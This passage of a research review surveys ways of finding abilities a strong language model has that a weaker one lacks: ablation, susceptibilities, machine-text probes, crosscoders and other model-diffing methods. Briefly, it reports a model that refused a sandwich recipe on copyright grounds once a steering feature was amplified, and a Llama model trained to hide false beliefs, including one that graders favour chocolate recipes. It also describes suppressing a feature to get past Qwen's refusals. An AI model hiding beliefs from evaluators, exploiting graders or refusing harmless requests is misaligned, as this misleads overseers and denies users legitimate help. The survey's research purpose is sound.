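The first term rewards predictions close to the bigram model's, the second rewards a small network, and the constant *c* sets the balance between them. Training gradually forced each switch towards 0 or 1. The switches didn't cover the embeddings, which convert tokens to numbers and back. Like the one-layer experiment, this one used the weak model's full next-token probabilities on natural text rather than text the weak model had written.

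Every model contained a subnetwork whose losses on individual tokens correlated at more than 0.95 with those of the bigram model. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork of fewer than 2 million weights, or 0.17 per cent of those outside the embeddings, had a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the whole model. Adding weights raised the correlation until the subnetwork had about 10 million, whatever the size of the model. Most of the subnetwork consisted of MLP weights, with the largest concentration in the first layer.

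These results help explain why large Pythia models did well on bigram text late in training, even though their predictions on natural text had moved away from bigram counts. A tiny part of the network still held the bigram knowledge, and the rest of the network normally altered that part's output.

When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetworks, the models' predictions became drastically worse. The later abilities evidently depend on the earlier ones, so identifying the old abilities in this way and removing them would not isolate the new ones. Chang and Bergen suggest building up from the bigram subnetwork instead. Ablation can show that a component is necessary for an ability, but the rest of the network may contribute most of the computation. Adding the component to a small network that researchers already understand would show whether it is sufficient to produce the ability.

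The subnetworks also changed during training, similar to the first-layer heads in the one-layer experiment. In the one-billion-parameter model, 500,000 weights could reproduce bigram predictions with an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000, but only 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had partly reused those weights for more subtle predictions. If this happens often, many components will have both old and new functions.

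Chang and Bergen also found bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, especially when they gave those models the embeddings of a trained model. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so finding a subnetwork that can do something doesn't prove that the full model uses it that way. However, the correlations were lower in untrained models, and removing the subnetworks damaged trained models, which suggests that trained models do rely on them.

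### Larger models and later methods

Researchers have since estimated learning coefficients in much larger models, including Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, 2025). But Timaeus's later work on individual components has mostly used a related quantity called a susceptibility. Baker, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Structural Inference* (2025), using the same two-layer model that Wang and colleagues had studied.

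A susceptibility measures how a component responds to a slight change in the data, such as adding 10 per cent more legal text. As in the estimate of the learning coefficient, a program draws random weight settings close to the current ones. For each setting, it records φ, the rise in the ordinary loss caused by changes to the component alone, and Δ*L*, the difference between the loss on the altered data and on the ordinary data. The susceptibility is

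χ = −Cov(φ, Δ*L*),

where Cov is the covariance. The researchers can also calculate it for a single token. After they subtract the component's average, a negative value suggests that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive one that it makes the token less likely.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for every head on tokens from subsets of the Pile and from a collection of code, then looked for the main patterns of variation. In all four training runs they examined, the second-largest pattern separated the induction heads and the heads that support them from the others, even though the method used no information about which heads belonged together.

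Susceptibilities might suit a comparison with a weaker model better than the learning coefficient does. Their definition allows the altered data to include a weaker model's text. The draws are centred on the target's weights and use its ordinary loss, so the weights wouldn't also need to be at a minimum of the loss on the weaker model's text. But all the data in this study came from natural sources. Measuring susceptibilities for all 384 heads at a single checkpoint cost about $2,000 for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and $5,000 for the 1.4-billion one.

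Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used susceptibilities to sort 780,000 tokens from the Pile according to how the heads of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model responded to them. They found 510 clusters, most with a recognisable theme. The same token could fall into different clusters depending on its function. An asterisk, for example, was in one cluster when it meant multiplication and in another when it marked italics. About half of the clusters matched features that another method had found in a slightly larger Pythia model.

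This comes closer to what an evaluator wants, because nobody had to specify the patterns in advance. But the clusters include everything the model responds to, old and new. Gordon and colleagues found that the small model's clusters still held together in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. Finding new abilities would require the reverse, looking for clusters in the large model that the small one lacks. This may be difficult, since the same procedure found only 241 to 358 clusters in the larger models, presumably because of the method's limits rather than a loss of ability. The researchers also note that nobody has yet shown that susceptibilities work on the largest current models.

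Ablation takes less computation. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) used it on models of about 3 billion parameters, in a way that resembles the two-by-two comparison. They looked for heads whose removal improves performance on a particular task. They ablated each head separately, kept the ten that looked most promising, and tried all 165 pairs and trios of them. They then tested the best choice on new questions, and performance improved in all twelve combinations of model and task. In the most striking case, removing at most three heads from SmolLM3 raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent.

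They also proved, for a highly simplified attention model trained on two conflicting tasks, that training can concentrate the conflict in one head. Removing that head improves performance on one task and worsens it on the other, even though the full model does as well as possible on the two combined. Natural text and a weaker model's text could conflict in the same way, and a head that encodes a new ability would then help on natural text and hurt on the weaker model's text. But the result also means that a head that hurts performance on one kind of text may do so for reasons unrelated to any gap between two models.

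Researchers could run the same search on a smaller model's text instead of the arithmetic questions, and measure the loss. A brief literature search found no study that has done this in a large model, either by ablating heads or by using sparse features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract to make a network easier to interpret.

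## Does the comparison reveal new abilities, or only that the text is machine-made?

A strong model may respond differently to natural text and a weaker model's text even when the weaker model lacks no relevant ability. One possible reason is adaptation, in which the strong model infers what kind of writing it is reading and changes its predictions to match. Another is recognition, in which the strong model's internal activity responds to signs that a machine wrote the text. Adaptation mostly hides new abilities when evaluators measure loss, while recognition mostly produces false signs of new abilities when they measure internal activity.

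### How long does the target keep expecting copies?

In the two-bit example, the target kept predicting that the second bit would copy the first, however often it was wrong. A more realistic target has seen many kinds of text in training and can shift between them. Suppose it starts each passage with odds of 99 to 1 that the text is natural rather than reference text. The second bit copies the first 90 per cent of the time in natural text and half the time in reference text.

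Each pair of bits changes these odds. A copy is 1.8 times as likely in natural text as in reference text, which is 0.848 bits of evidence for natural text. A mismatch is five times as likely in reference text, which is 2.322 bits of evidence for reference text. Copies and mismatches are equally common in reference text, so the average pair there provides (2.322 − 0.848)/2 = 0.737 bits of evidence that the text is not natural. The target that never adapts has the same extra loss per pair, because both quantities are the KL divergence from the reference to that target.

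Odds of 99 to 1 amount to log₂ 99 = 6.63 bits, so the target needs about 6.63/0.737 = 9 pairs to reach even odds. The figures for a typical passage are:

| Pairs read | Odds that the text is natural | Predicted chance of a copy | Extra loss on the next pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 89.6% | 0.71 |
| 9 | 1 to 1 | 70% | 0.13 |
| 18 | 1 to 99 | 50.4% | less than 0.001 |

The target gives every passage at least 1 per cent of the probability that the reference gives it, so its total loss on any passage exceeds the reference's by at most log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Over 1,000 pairs, this is less than 0.007 bits per pair, compared with 0.737 for the target that never adapts. Even a target that started much more confident, at odds of a million to one, would still reach even odds after only about 27 pairs.

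Adaptation therefore removes the clearest sign that a capability is new. Ablating the copying component lowers an unadapted target's loss on reference text, but hardly changes that loss once the target has adapted. The ablation still raises the loss on natural text, so copying still looks new, though the evidence is weaker.

The comparison may also misclassify in-context learning, the ability to adapt to a text while reading it. This ability is new relative to an n-gram model, which lacks it. But ablating the components responsible would probably raise the target's loss on both texts, because the target would go back to predicting patterns that the reference text lacks. The comparison treats a rise on both texts as a sign of an old ability.

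Adaptation could even make an old ability look new. Suppose the reference model adds correctly but writes clumsily, and clumsy natural text often contains wrong sums. The target may then predict wrong answers in the reference text, so its arithmetic components would help less there than on natural text. An evaluator might conclude that the reference model can't add.

### Learning the statistics of a single passage

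The copying target selects between two kinds of text that it has already learned. A model can also learn an unfamiliar kind from the passage itself. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on sequences made up of two or three distinct symbols. Each sequence came from a different randomly chosen bigram model (a Markov chain), so a network could predict well only by estimating that model's probabilities from the symbols so far.

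The best estimate comes from counting. If a symbol has already had *N* successors in the sequence, and a particular symbol was the successor *c* times, the probability that it comes next is

(*c* + 1) / (*N* + *k*),

where *k* is the number of different symbols. The added 1 reflects the assumption that all sets of probabilities were equally likely beforehand. In the sequence 2 3 2 1 2, for example, 3 has followed 2 once and 1 has followed it once. The estimate for the next symbol is therefore 2/5 for 3, 2/5 for 1 and 1/5 for another 2.

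The trained networks came close to this ideal using two layers. In the first layer, each position attends to the previous one and stores its symbol. In the second, the latest position attends to every position that stored a symbol matching its own, and the network predicts the next symbol from how often each symbol appears at those positions. Edelman and colleagues call this mechanism a statistical induction head.

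The networks learned in stages. They first gave every symbol the same probability, then used the frequency of each symbol in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to using pairs of symbols. In-context learning appeared in the same order in Pythia, whose loss by position showed that it adapted to unigram text well before bigram text.

These networks show that a transformer can adapt to a passage by counting, but they are very different from language models. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the experiments assumed unlimited training data and didn't explore the effect of changing the distribution of Markov chains. Language also has far more symbols. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 2,000-token passage contains only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so counting alone can't recover a bigram model of English. A large model reading bigram text probably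 combines counts from the passage with bigram knowledge from its training.

### Do models imitate poor code?

Code is a good place to look for adaptation to weak writing because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes such an experiment on Codex, an early OpenAI model. The researchers gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three other problems with solutions. The solutions were either correct or contained a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one.

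Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy examples, so their ability to program had not got worse. The paper treats the growing gap as unwanted imitation, because buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code.

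Alternatively, the buggy examples may have been so unusual that they confused the model. The Codex researchers thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because the model's training data contained plenty of poor code and they had chosen common types of bug. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

A later experiment found a much larger effect. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reversed one operator in an unfinished program, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and had models complete it. The pass rate of a 2-billion-parameter model fell from 54.9 to 3.1 per cent, which was lower than the 9.3 per cent it achieved with no partial code. This result is harder to interpret because the model had to build on the faulty line, which can make a correct program difficult or impossible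 to write. The bugs in the Codex experiment were in separate programs, so they didn't make the new problem any harder.

Current models also reproduce flaws from their context. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on 145 tasks based on real security flaws. Adding one piece of insecure code to the context raised the share of working but vulnerable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even when the context also showed the correct safeguard. Security-themed code from an unrelated project, added as a placebo, had almost no effect. The models therefore seem to respond more to specific code than to its general theme, which looks less like a broad inference about the writer's competence.

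All of these experiments measured the code that models wrote. They make it plausible that a strong model uses some of its abilities less when it reads a weaker model's text, but they don't show which abilities or by how much. A more direct test would measure a model's loss on correct code after good examples and after bad ones.

### Detecting machine text inside a network

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations. If a probe can distinguish human text from machine text, the activations must contain some information about the difference, whether or not the network uses it.

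In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran human and machine texts through Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text and compressed each layer's activations to 100 numbers, about 2.4 per cent of the original. They then trained one linear probe per layer and averaged the probes' scores. They tested the method on 16 data sets from four benchmarks, covering different subjects, languages, text generators and writing tasks, with 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts in each data set.

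They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes had AUCs of 0.896 to 1.000 on the kind of text they were trained on, and averaged 0.809 to 0.991 when trained on a different part of the same benchmark. The probes came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 training texts.

Signs of machine text are therefore very easy to find in this network. An evaluator who compared a target's activations on natural and reference text would probably find differences even if the reference model had every ability that mattered. Quaremba and colleagues also found that activations on machine text varied less and in fewer directions. This might affect any measure of how much information a component holds, because less varied text may require less information.

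*RepreGuard* (2025) reports similar success with a method that finds the main differences in activation between paired human and machine texts. The method's average AUC was 0.949. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B were much the same on both kinds of text for about the first 20 tokens and in roughly the first 11 of its 32 layers, and then diverged. Results depended heavily on which network processed the text. Of two networks with 2.7 billion parameters, one gave an average AUC of 0.941 and the other 0.497, which is no better than guessing.

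In *Steer-to-Detect*, Liang and Li (2026) found that the activations for human and machine text often overlap considerably. They improved detection by adding a learned vector to the network's activations, which pushed the two groups apart. They averaged their measurements over several layers and tokens, while Quaremba's probes could pick out the most useful information in each layer. This may be why Quaremba found a clean separation and they did not.

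### What do the probes respond to?

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives evidence that the signs of machine text are often simple features of vocabulary and style. Laubrock studied six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after training as an assistant. They read 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries in German. Recent models such as GPT-5.4 wrote the machine texts on the same topics as the human ones.

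The probes' median AUCs, converted from the measure he used, were about 0.83 for chats, 0.97 for newspapers and nearly 1.00 for textbooks. But a classifier that used only word frequencies did as well or better, with 0.89 for chats and at least 0.99 for the others. Even a probe on the average of the tokens' starting vectors, before the network had processed them, reached about 0.85 for chats. Success at detecting machine text is therefore no evidence that a network has computed anything sophisticated about the text.

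The signs also varied between kinds of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspapers to chats, the AUC fell to between 0.34 and 0.37, so the probes usually rated human messages as more machine-like. Probes trained on chats did better on newspapers, at 0.60 to 0.73. He concludes that no single direction in the activations indicates machine authorship across text types.

This appears to conflict with the good transfer that Quaremba and colleagues found, but they tested transfer only within a benchmark, whose parts probably have more in common than Laubrock's separately assembled collections. Their probes for different benchmarks pointed in only moderately similar directions, and they say that their results don't establish a universal direction. An evaluator therefore can't expect to find the direction for machine text once and subtract it from every later comparison.

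A network may also contain this information without using it. When Laubrock asked the models directly who had written a text, their answers were often near chance and sometimes worse. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7 per cent of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14 per cent. Measuring loss or ablating components is therefore a safer way to find new abilities than examining activations, because a component's response to machine text affects the loss only if it changes the predictions.

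Some responses to machine text are useful, though, because text can look machine-made when it loses track of its topic or contradicts itself, and the comparison should detect these weaknesses. The generators in Laubrock's study were strong models, whose writing probably differed from people's more in style than in competence. Text from a weak reference model would differ from people's writing in both style and competence.

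### Marks left by sampling

The same model can produce very different text depending on the sampling method. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They generated text by drawing from all tokens, from only the 40 most likely, or from the most likely tokens up to a total probability of 96 per cent (nucleus sampling). For each method, they trained a detector on about 250,000 generated samples and as many human texts.

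On passages of 192 tokens, the detectors achieved the following accuracies, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Detector trained on | Tested on top 40 | Tested on nucleus | Tested on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Nucleus | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| All tokens | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |

GPT-2 had the same abilities throughout, so the differences came entirely from the sampling method. A detector trained on text from one sampling method could be useless on text from another. Drawing from the top 40 tokens makes common words appear too often, and a classifier based only on word counts could identify the resulting text with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with about 60 per cent for the other methods.

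The start of a passage can also reveal that a machine wrote it. With no opening text, the top-40 method always begins with one of the same 40 tokens. A detector identified these samples with about 90 per cent accuracy from only two tokens. Starting each passage with one token of human text reduced accuracy to about 65 per cent.

Reading the samples is a poor way to check for such problems. Trained human judges found the top-40 text the hardest to identify as machine-written, although it was the easiest for the automatic detectors. People noticed mistakes in meaning, which truncation reduces, but missed the unusual word frequencies it creates.

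Repetition causes a different problem. If the reference gets stuck in loops, components that complete repeated sequences are unusually useful on its text, so ablating them would raise the loss there for a reason largely unrelated to what the small model has learned. Evaluators can look for loops by measuring how often sequences repeat. To look for the drift that Cao and colleagues found in long passages, they can measure how the reference's uncertainty changes over a passage.

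Text sampled from an n-gram model's full probabilities has fewer of these marks. Its overall word frequencies match the corpus, which removes the main cue that word-count classifiers use, and its errors don't build up because each token depends only on the few before it.

### Controls for adaptation and recognition

Several controls can separate these explanations from a real gap in ability:

| Control | What it can rule out | Use in published studies |
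|---|---|---|
| Text from the target itself | Sampling marks, drift and general signs of machine text | None found for this purpose |
| Text from an equally strong model | The same, and anything peculiar to the target's own text | Rende and colleagues, for one clone |
| Another seed of the reference | Accidents of one training run | None found |
| Natural contexts with only the next token replaced | Adaptation to, or recognition of, a weak writer | Wang and colleagues; Chang and Bergen |
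| Loss by position | Adaptation during a passage | Belrose and colleagues |
| Matched topics and lengths | Differences in subject and length | Laubrock, for probes; Xia and colleagues, in part |

Text from the target itself is useful because it was written by a model with all of the target's abilities. If a component responds the same way to the target's text and the reference's text, but differently to natural text, the cause is probably something the two machine texts share. The evaluator should sample from both models with the same settings and use passages of the same length.

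However, the target may predict its own text unusually well, so a valuable second check is to test it on text from an equally strong model that was trained separately and has about the same loss on natural text. If the target predicts the weak model's text poorly but not the other strong model's, machine authorship alone is an unlikely explanation.

The Wikipedia clone that Rende and colleagues made with a fully trained network comes close to this control. All their clones were machine-made, so recognizing machine text can't easily explain why the target kept improving on that clone but not on those with only low-order interactions.

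Changing the seed means training the reference again from another random starting point. If a supposed new ability appears with one seed but not another, it may depend on stock phrases that one reference happened to learn. Suitable models exist among the fifty language-model training runs that *PolyPythias* (2025) examines. But a weak model's text still reads like a weak model's whichever seed is used, so this control does little about adaptation or recognition. An n-gram model has no random starting point, so the equivalent check is to draw a new sample.

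Natural contexts give the strongest protection. If only the next token comes from the reference, the target makes its prediction from natural text alone, so there is no weak writer to adapt to or recognise, and drift can't build up. Wang and colleagues' comparison avoids both problems this way.

An evaluator can look for adaptation in whole passages by subtracting the reference's loss from the target's at each position. In the copying example, the difference falls from 0.71 bits to almost nothing within 18 pairs. A difference that stays level suggests that the target isn't adapting much. With a neural reference, though, adaptation may lower the difference while drift raises it, so the difference could stay level even when both occur. Short passages reduce both effects, but they don't test abilities that depend on distant context.

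Adaptation may explain the second fall in Pythia's loss on n-gram text, but it can't easily explain the earlier rise, because successful adaptation lowers the loss. If anything, it would have made the rise look smaller than it was. Belrose and colleagues' runs with other seeds of the target can't distinguish a missing ability from a reaction to strange text.

The easiest way to match topics is to have the reference continue the opening of a real document, then compare its continuation with the original one, cut to the same length. Xia and colleagues used real openings of five tokens, which is enough to suggest a topic but not to keep a small model on it. Laubrock matched texts more thoroughly. He cut every chat message to 25 words and kept all texts based on the same human original together when dividing the data for training and testing, so a probe couldn't succeed by remembering a topic.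 The probes still worked, so vocabulary and style are the most likely explanations. A word-frequency classifier is a simple way to check for these in any comparison. If it separates the two texts as well as a component's activity does, that activity is weak evidence of a new ability.

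## Is it better to compare the two models directly on natural text?

It is usually better to start by running both models on the same natural text, or giving them the same prompts, and looking for differences than to use a weaker model's text. Most work on model diffing does this. It avoids strange input, and any difference it finds occurs on the kind of text people care about. But it tends to find many differences, few of which show that the stronger model has learned something the weaker one lacks.

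### Subtracting one loss from the other

The simplest version subtracts the target's loss from the reference's at every token. A positive difference means the target gave the next token in the text a higher probability than the reference did. The average difference over a long text is the target's overall gain, and the individual differences show where the gain comes from.

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison between language models whose weights started at different sizes, using probabilities instead of losses. Over 4 billion tokens, most predictions hardly changed or got slightly worse, while a minority improved a lot. The improvement was mainly in predictions that depended on earlier context. An evaluator may therefore need to examine only a small share of the text.

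However, a single token is weak evidence. In the earlier two-bit example, the target has learned that the second bit copies the first 90 per cent of the time. Its loss is 0.848 bits lower than the reference's when the copy happens and 2.322 bits higher when it doesn't. An evaluator who looked first at the largest differences in either direction would see only the one case in ten where the target did worse. To find the rule, the evaluator must group similar cases and average them.

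Comparing models from different families causes further problems. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tests whether a model predicts a sentence better if its training data contained more copies of it, using the difference between OLMo-2 and Pythia models' losses on the same sentences. This controls for differences between sentences, but the two families still split text into different tokens. One family may also be better at predicting a particular author, period or style for reasons unrelated to copies, so the paper tests for significance within each book. Similarly, a target may predict Victorian novels unusually well just because its training data contained more of them.

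### Which words does a larger model predict better?

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automates the grouping. It represents each word in a text by 770 numbers. A separate network, Longformer, supplies 768 that describe the word and its context, and the other two are the probabilities that the two models gave the word. If a word consists of several tokens, BehaviorBox multiplies their probabilities, so it can compare models with different tokenizers.

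They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each item as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case about 50 of 3,000 per word. They scaled up the two probabilities so that the other 768 numbers wouldn't outweigh them. For each feature, they collected the words that activated it most strongly, up to 50. They kept the feature if the two models' probabilities for those words typically differed by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described what the words had in common, and the researchers checked its descriptions.

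Tjuatja and Neubig applied this to about 80 million words of web pages, books, academic papers and code. The 13-billion-parameter models had lower perplexity per word than the 7-billion-parameter ones (8.77 against 9.86 for Llama 2, and 8.76 against 9.80 for OLMo 2). In each family, the larger model did better on eight of the listed features and the smaller on five.

The larger models were better at predicting dialect, unusual spellings and the formatting of bibliographies and old records. For example, where a writer had spelled "would" as "wood", the larger OLMo model typically gave "wood" nearly five times the probability that the smaller one did. The smaller Llama model was better at predicting tabs in stories. Four of the five features that the smaller OLMo model predicted better were versions of the same standard note about illustrations in a file.

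None of these differences looks like an ability that would worry an evaluator. The number of features is also a poor measure of how much more one model can do. Tjuatja and Neubig found the most features when they compared Llama and OLMo models of the same size, whose perplexities differed by less than 0.1. The chat version of Llama 2 had a higher perplexity than the original (13.9 against 9.9), yet 17 of the 26 features favoured it. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point also produced partly different features.

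Grouping by the word that actually appeared can also make a worse model look better. Suppose commas make up 20 per cent of the words in some context. One model gives a comma the correct probability of 0.2, and another gives it 0.3. The second model's loss on commas is 0.58 bits lower, but its predictions are worse overall because it also gives commas too much probability where other words appear. Some of the differences reported in *BehaviorBox* may arise this way. Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings on which either Llama or OLMo did better and had both 13-billion-parameter models generate text freely. For six of the eight, the model that did better on the string also generated it significantly more often. This is evidence, as they say, that the features carry over to generation, but a model that gave commas too much probability would also generate more of them.

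### Matching features inside two networks

A crosscoder compares the models' internal activations instead of their predictions. It is a sparse autoencoder that describes both networks with one set of features. For a text *x*, it calculates how active each feature *j* is, written *f*ⱼ(*x*), and reconstructs the activations of models A and B as

A: Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) · **a**ⱼ + constant

B: Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) · **b**ⱼ + constant.

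Both models share the feature's activity *f*ⱼ, but each has its own direction for it, **a**ⱼ or **b**ⱼ. If **b**ⱼ has almost zero length, the feature doesn't help reconstruct model B, so researchers class it as exclusive to A. If both directions have a substantial length, the feature is shared.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this classification can be badly wrong. The original crosscoder keeps its descriptions simple by applying a penalty of *f*ⱼ × (length of **a**ⱼ + length of **b**ⱼ) to each feature. Suppose both models represent the same concept with directions of length 1. The penalty is 2*f* for one shared feature and *f* + *f* for two separate features, each exclusive to one model, so it does not favor the shared feature. The penalty can also shrink a model's direction to zero when that model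 uses the concept only weakly.

Minder and colleagues compared the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model before and after chat training. The original method found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version, but many were also present in the earlier one. The problem largely disappeared when they limited the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths, because one shared feature then takes up fewer places than two separate ones. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that false positives may remain. Further training can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and these methods can't yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

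*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended the method to models with different architectures. Ordinary crosscoders tend to find shared features because those help reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives.

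They then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations matched across the two tokenizers. One feature found only in Qwen controlled alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered more truthfully when they turned the feature down and produced propaganda-like text when they turned it up. Changing the corresponding direction in Llama had almost no effect. The researchers also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama.

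In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. When they turned it up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They hadn't known about this difference beforehand, so it is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected.

These were a few successes selected from 131,072 features, of which the researchers had reserved 5 per cent for one model or the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features classed as exclusive do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend the method only for producing a list of candidates, which researchers should then test by other means. The results also vary between runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and more specific features about Chinese politics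 in only two or three.

Even a correctly identified exclusive feature doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may well encode the Communist Party's views in a way that no single direction captures. Also, the most striking features concern opinions and refusals, which are tendencies rather than abilities.

### Asking a language model to describe the difference

A much simpler approach is to give both models the same prompts and have a third language model describe how their answers differ. Kempf and colleagues compared this baseline with a method based on sparse autoencoders. Both methods used the two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

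In the baseline, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". In the other method, the researchers ran all the answers through a separate network with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers. Neither method needs access to the weights of the models being compared.

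The researchers measured five things:

- **Frequency:** the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appeared
- **Accuracy:** how often, when it appeared, the hypothesis identified the right model
- **Interestingness:** an average rating from three language models
- **Abstraction:** how general the hypothesis was, rated in the same way
- **Acceptance rate:** the share of hypotheses that a language-model judge accepted on the original answers

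The two methods did about equally well on frequency and accuracy, measured on 500 new prompts, and on interestingness. The baseline's hypotheses were more general and usually had a higher acceptance rate. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for instance, the baseline's hypothesis was that one used more tables, while the sparse-autoencoder method's hypothesis was that one used more vertical bars and hyphens.

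In one of the three tests, both methods missed an important difference. Fine-tuning had taught one model to assume that its user was female, but this hardly ever showed in its answers to these prompts. A new ability could go unnoticed for the same reason, since ordinary users rarely ask for anything that only the stronger model can do. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens on which two models' predictions differed most and found mainly formatting, which suggests that it is hard to describe an ability from a list of token-level differences.

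The main risk with written hypotheses is that a language model will always produce one, even when there is no real difference to describe. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a safeguard. A second language model scores how well new texts fit each hypothesis, without being told which model wrote them. The researchers then test whether the scores separate the two models, and correct for testing many hypotheses at once.

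### Traces of training in unrelated text

If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other (the same model after further training on a smaller data set), comparing them can reveal what the extra training was about, even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran both models on the first few tokens of 10,000 web texts. At each position, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts.

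They interpreted this average difference in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name related words, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "Culinary" and the second produced text about cakes, although the web texts were unrelated to baking.

They tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. A language-model agent given the results identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that did not have the results, but could send up to 50 prompts to both versions, identified it for 39 per cent.

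The traces seem to come from overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always making cake-related text more likely. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text weakened the traces so much that the agent generally failed, and broad training for chat left little or no trace. An evaluator therefore can't expect this method to show what a large model has learned from varied data but a small one hasn't.

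Kocher, West and colleagues (*Diff Mining*, 2026) got better results using only the models' outputs. At each position in ordinary web text, they found the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most after fine-tuning, then identified the tokens that appeared most often across positions. This still worked when the training data included twice as much ordinary text as specialised text. Other researchers amplify the difference between the two models' scores while sampling, to bring out rare behaviour.

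Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs and then to hide them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" was among them, because the model falsely believed that systems for grading AI answers give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. But some of the tokens the method finds are incidental. In another model, one group consisted almost entirely of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents.

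### Needs, findings and false positives

The approaches differ mainly in how much access they need and what kind of difference they reveal:

| Approach | Needs | Finds | Common source of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in loss | Both models' probabilities for the same text | Tokens that one model predicts better | Chance and familiar subjects |
| *BehaviorBox* | The same, plus a network that represents context | Groups of similar words | Words that one model expects too often |
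| Crosscoders | Both models' activations and matched tokens | Internal features | Concepts that both models have but represent differently |
| Descriptions by a language model | Only the models' answers | Differences in style and behaviour | Hypotheses that fail on new prompts |
| Activation differences | Activations of a model before and after fine-tuning | The subject of narrow training | Effects of overfitting |
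| *Diff Mining* | Output scores and a shared tokenizer | Words that training made more likely | Quirks of the training documents |
| A weaker model's text | Samples from the reference and the target's probabilities, plus the target's weights for ablation | Structure that the reference doesn't use | Reactions to strange or machine-made text |

Only some of these approaches work with an n-gram model, whose limits we know exactly. An n-gram model has no activations for a crosscoder to match and can't answer prompts. But it assigns probabilities to text, so an evaluator can sample from it or subtract its loss on natural text from a neural network's loss on the same text.

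False positives are hard to count, partly because researchers define them differently. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces a crosscoder designed to find small differences and reports no false positives "at the method level" across ten fine-tuned models, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for sparse-autoencoder methods. But here a false positive means that a method found no feature with a confirmed effect on a model's behaviour, which most people would call a miss. Under this definition, a method could return many spurious features without counting as a false positive, as long as one feature was real.

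### What does the weaker model's text add?

The main advantage of using a weaker model's text is that structure only the stronger model has learned should be useless there. In natural text, several clues often point to the same word, so a model can learn to use a new clue without changing its predictions much.

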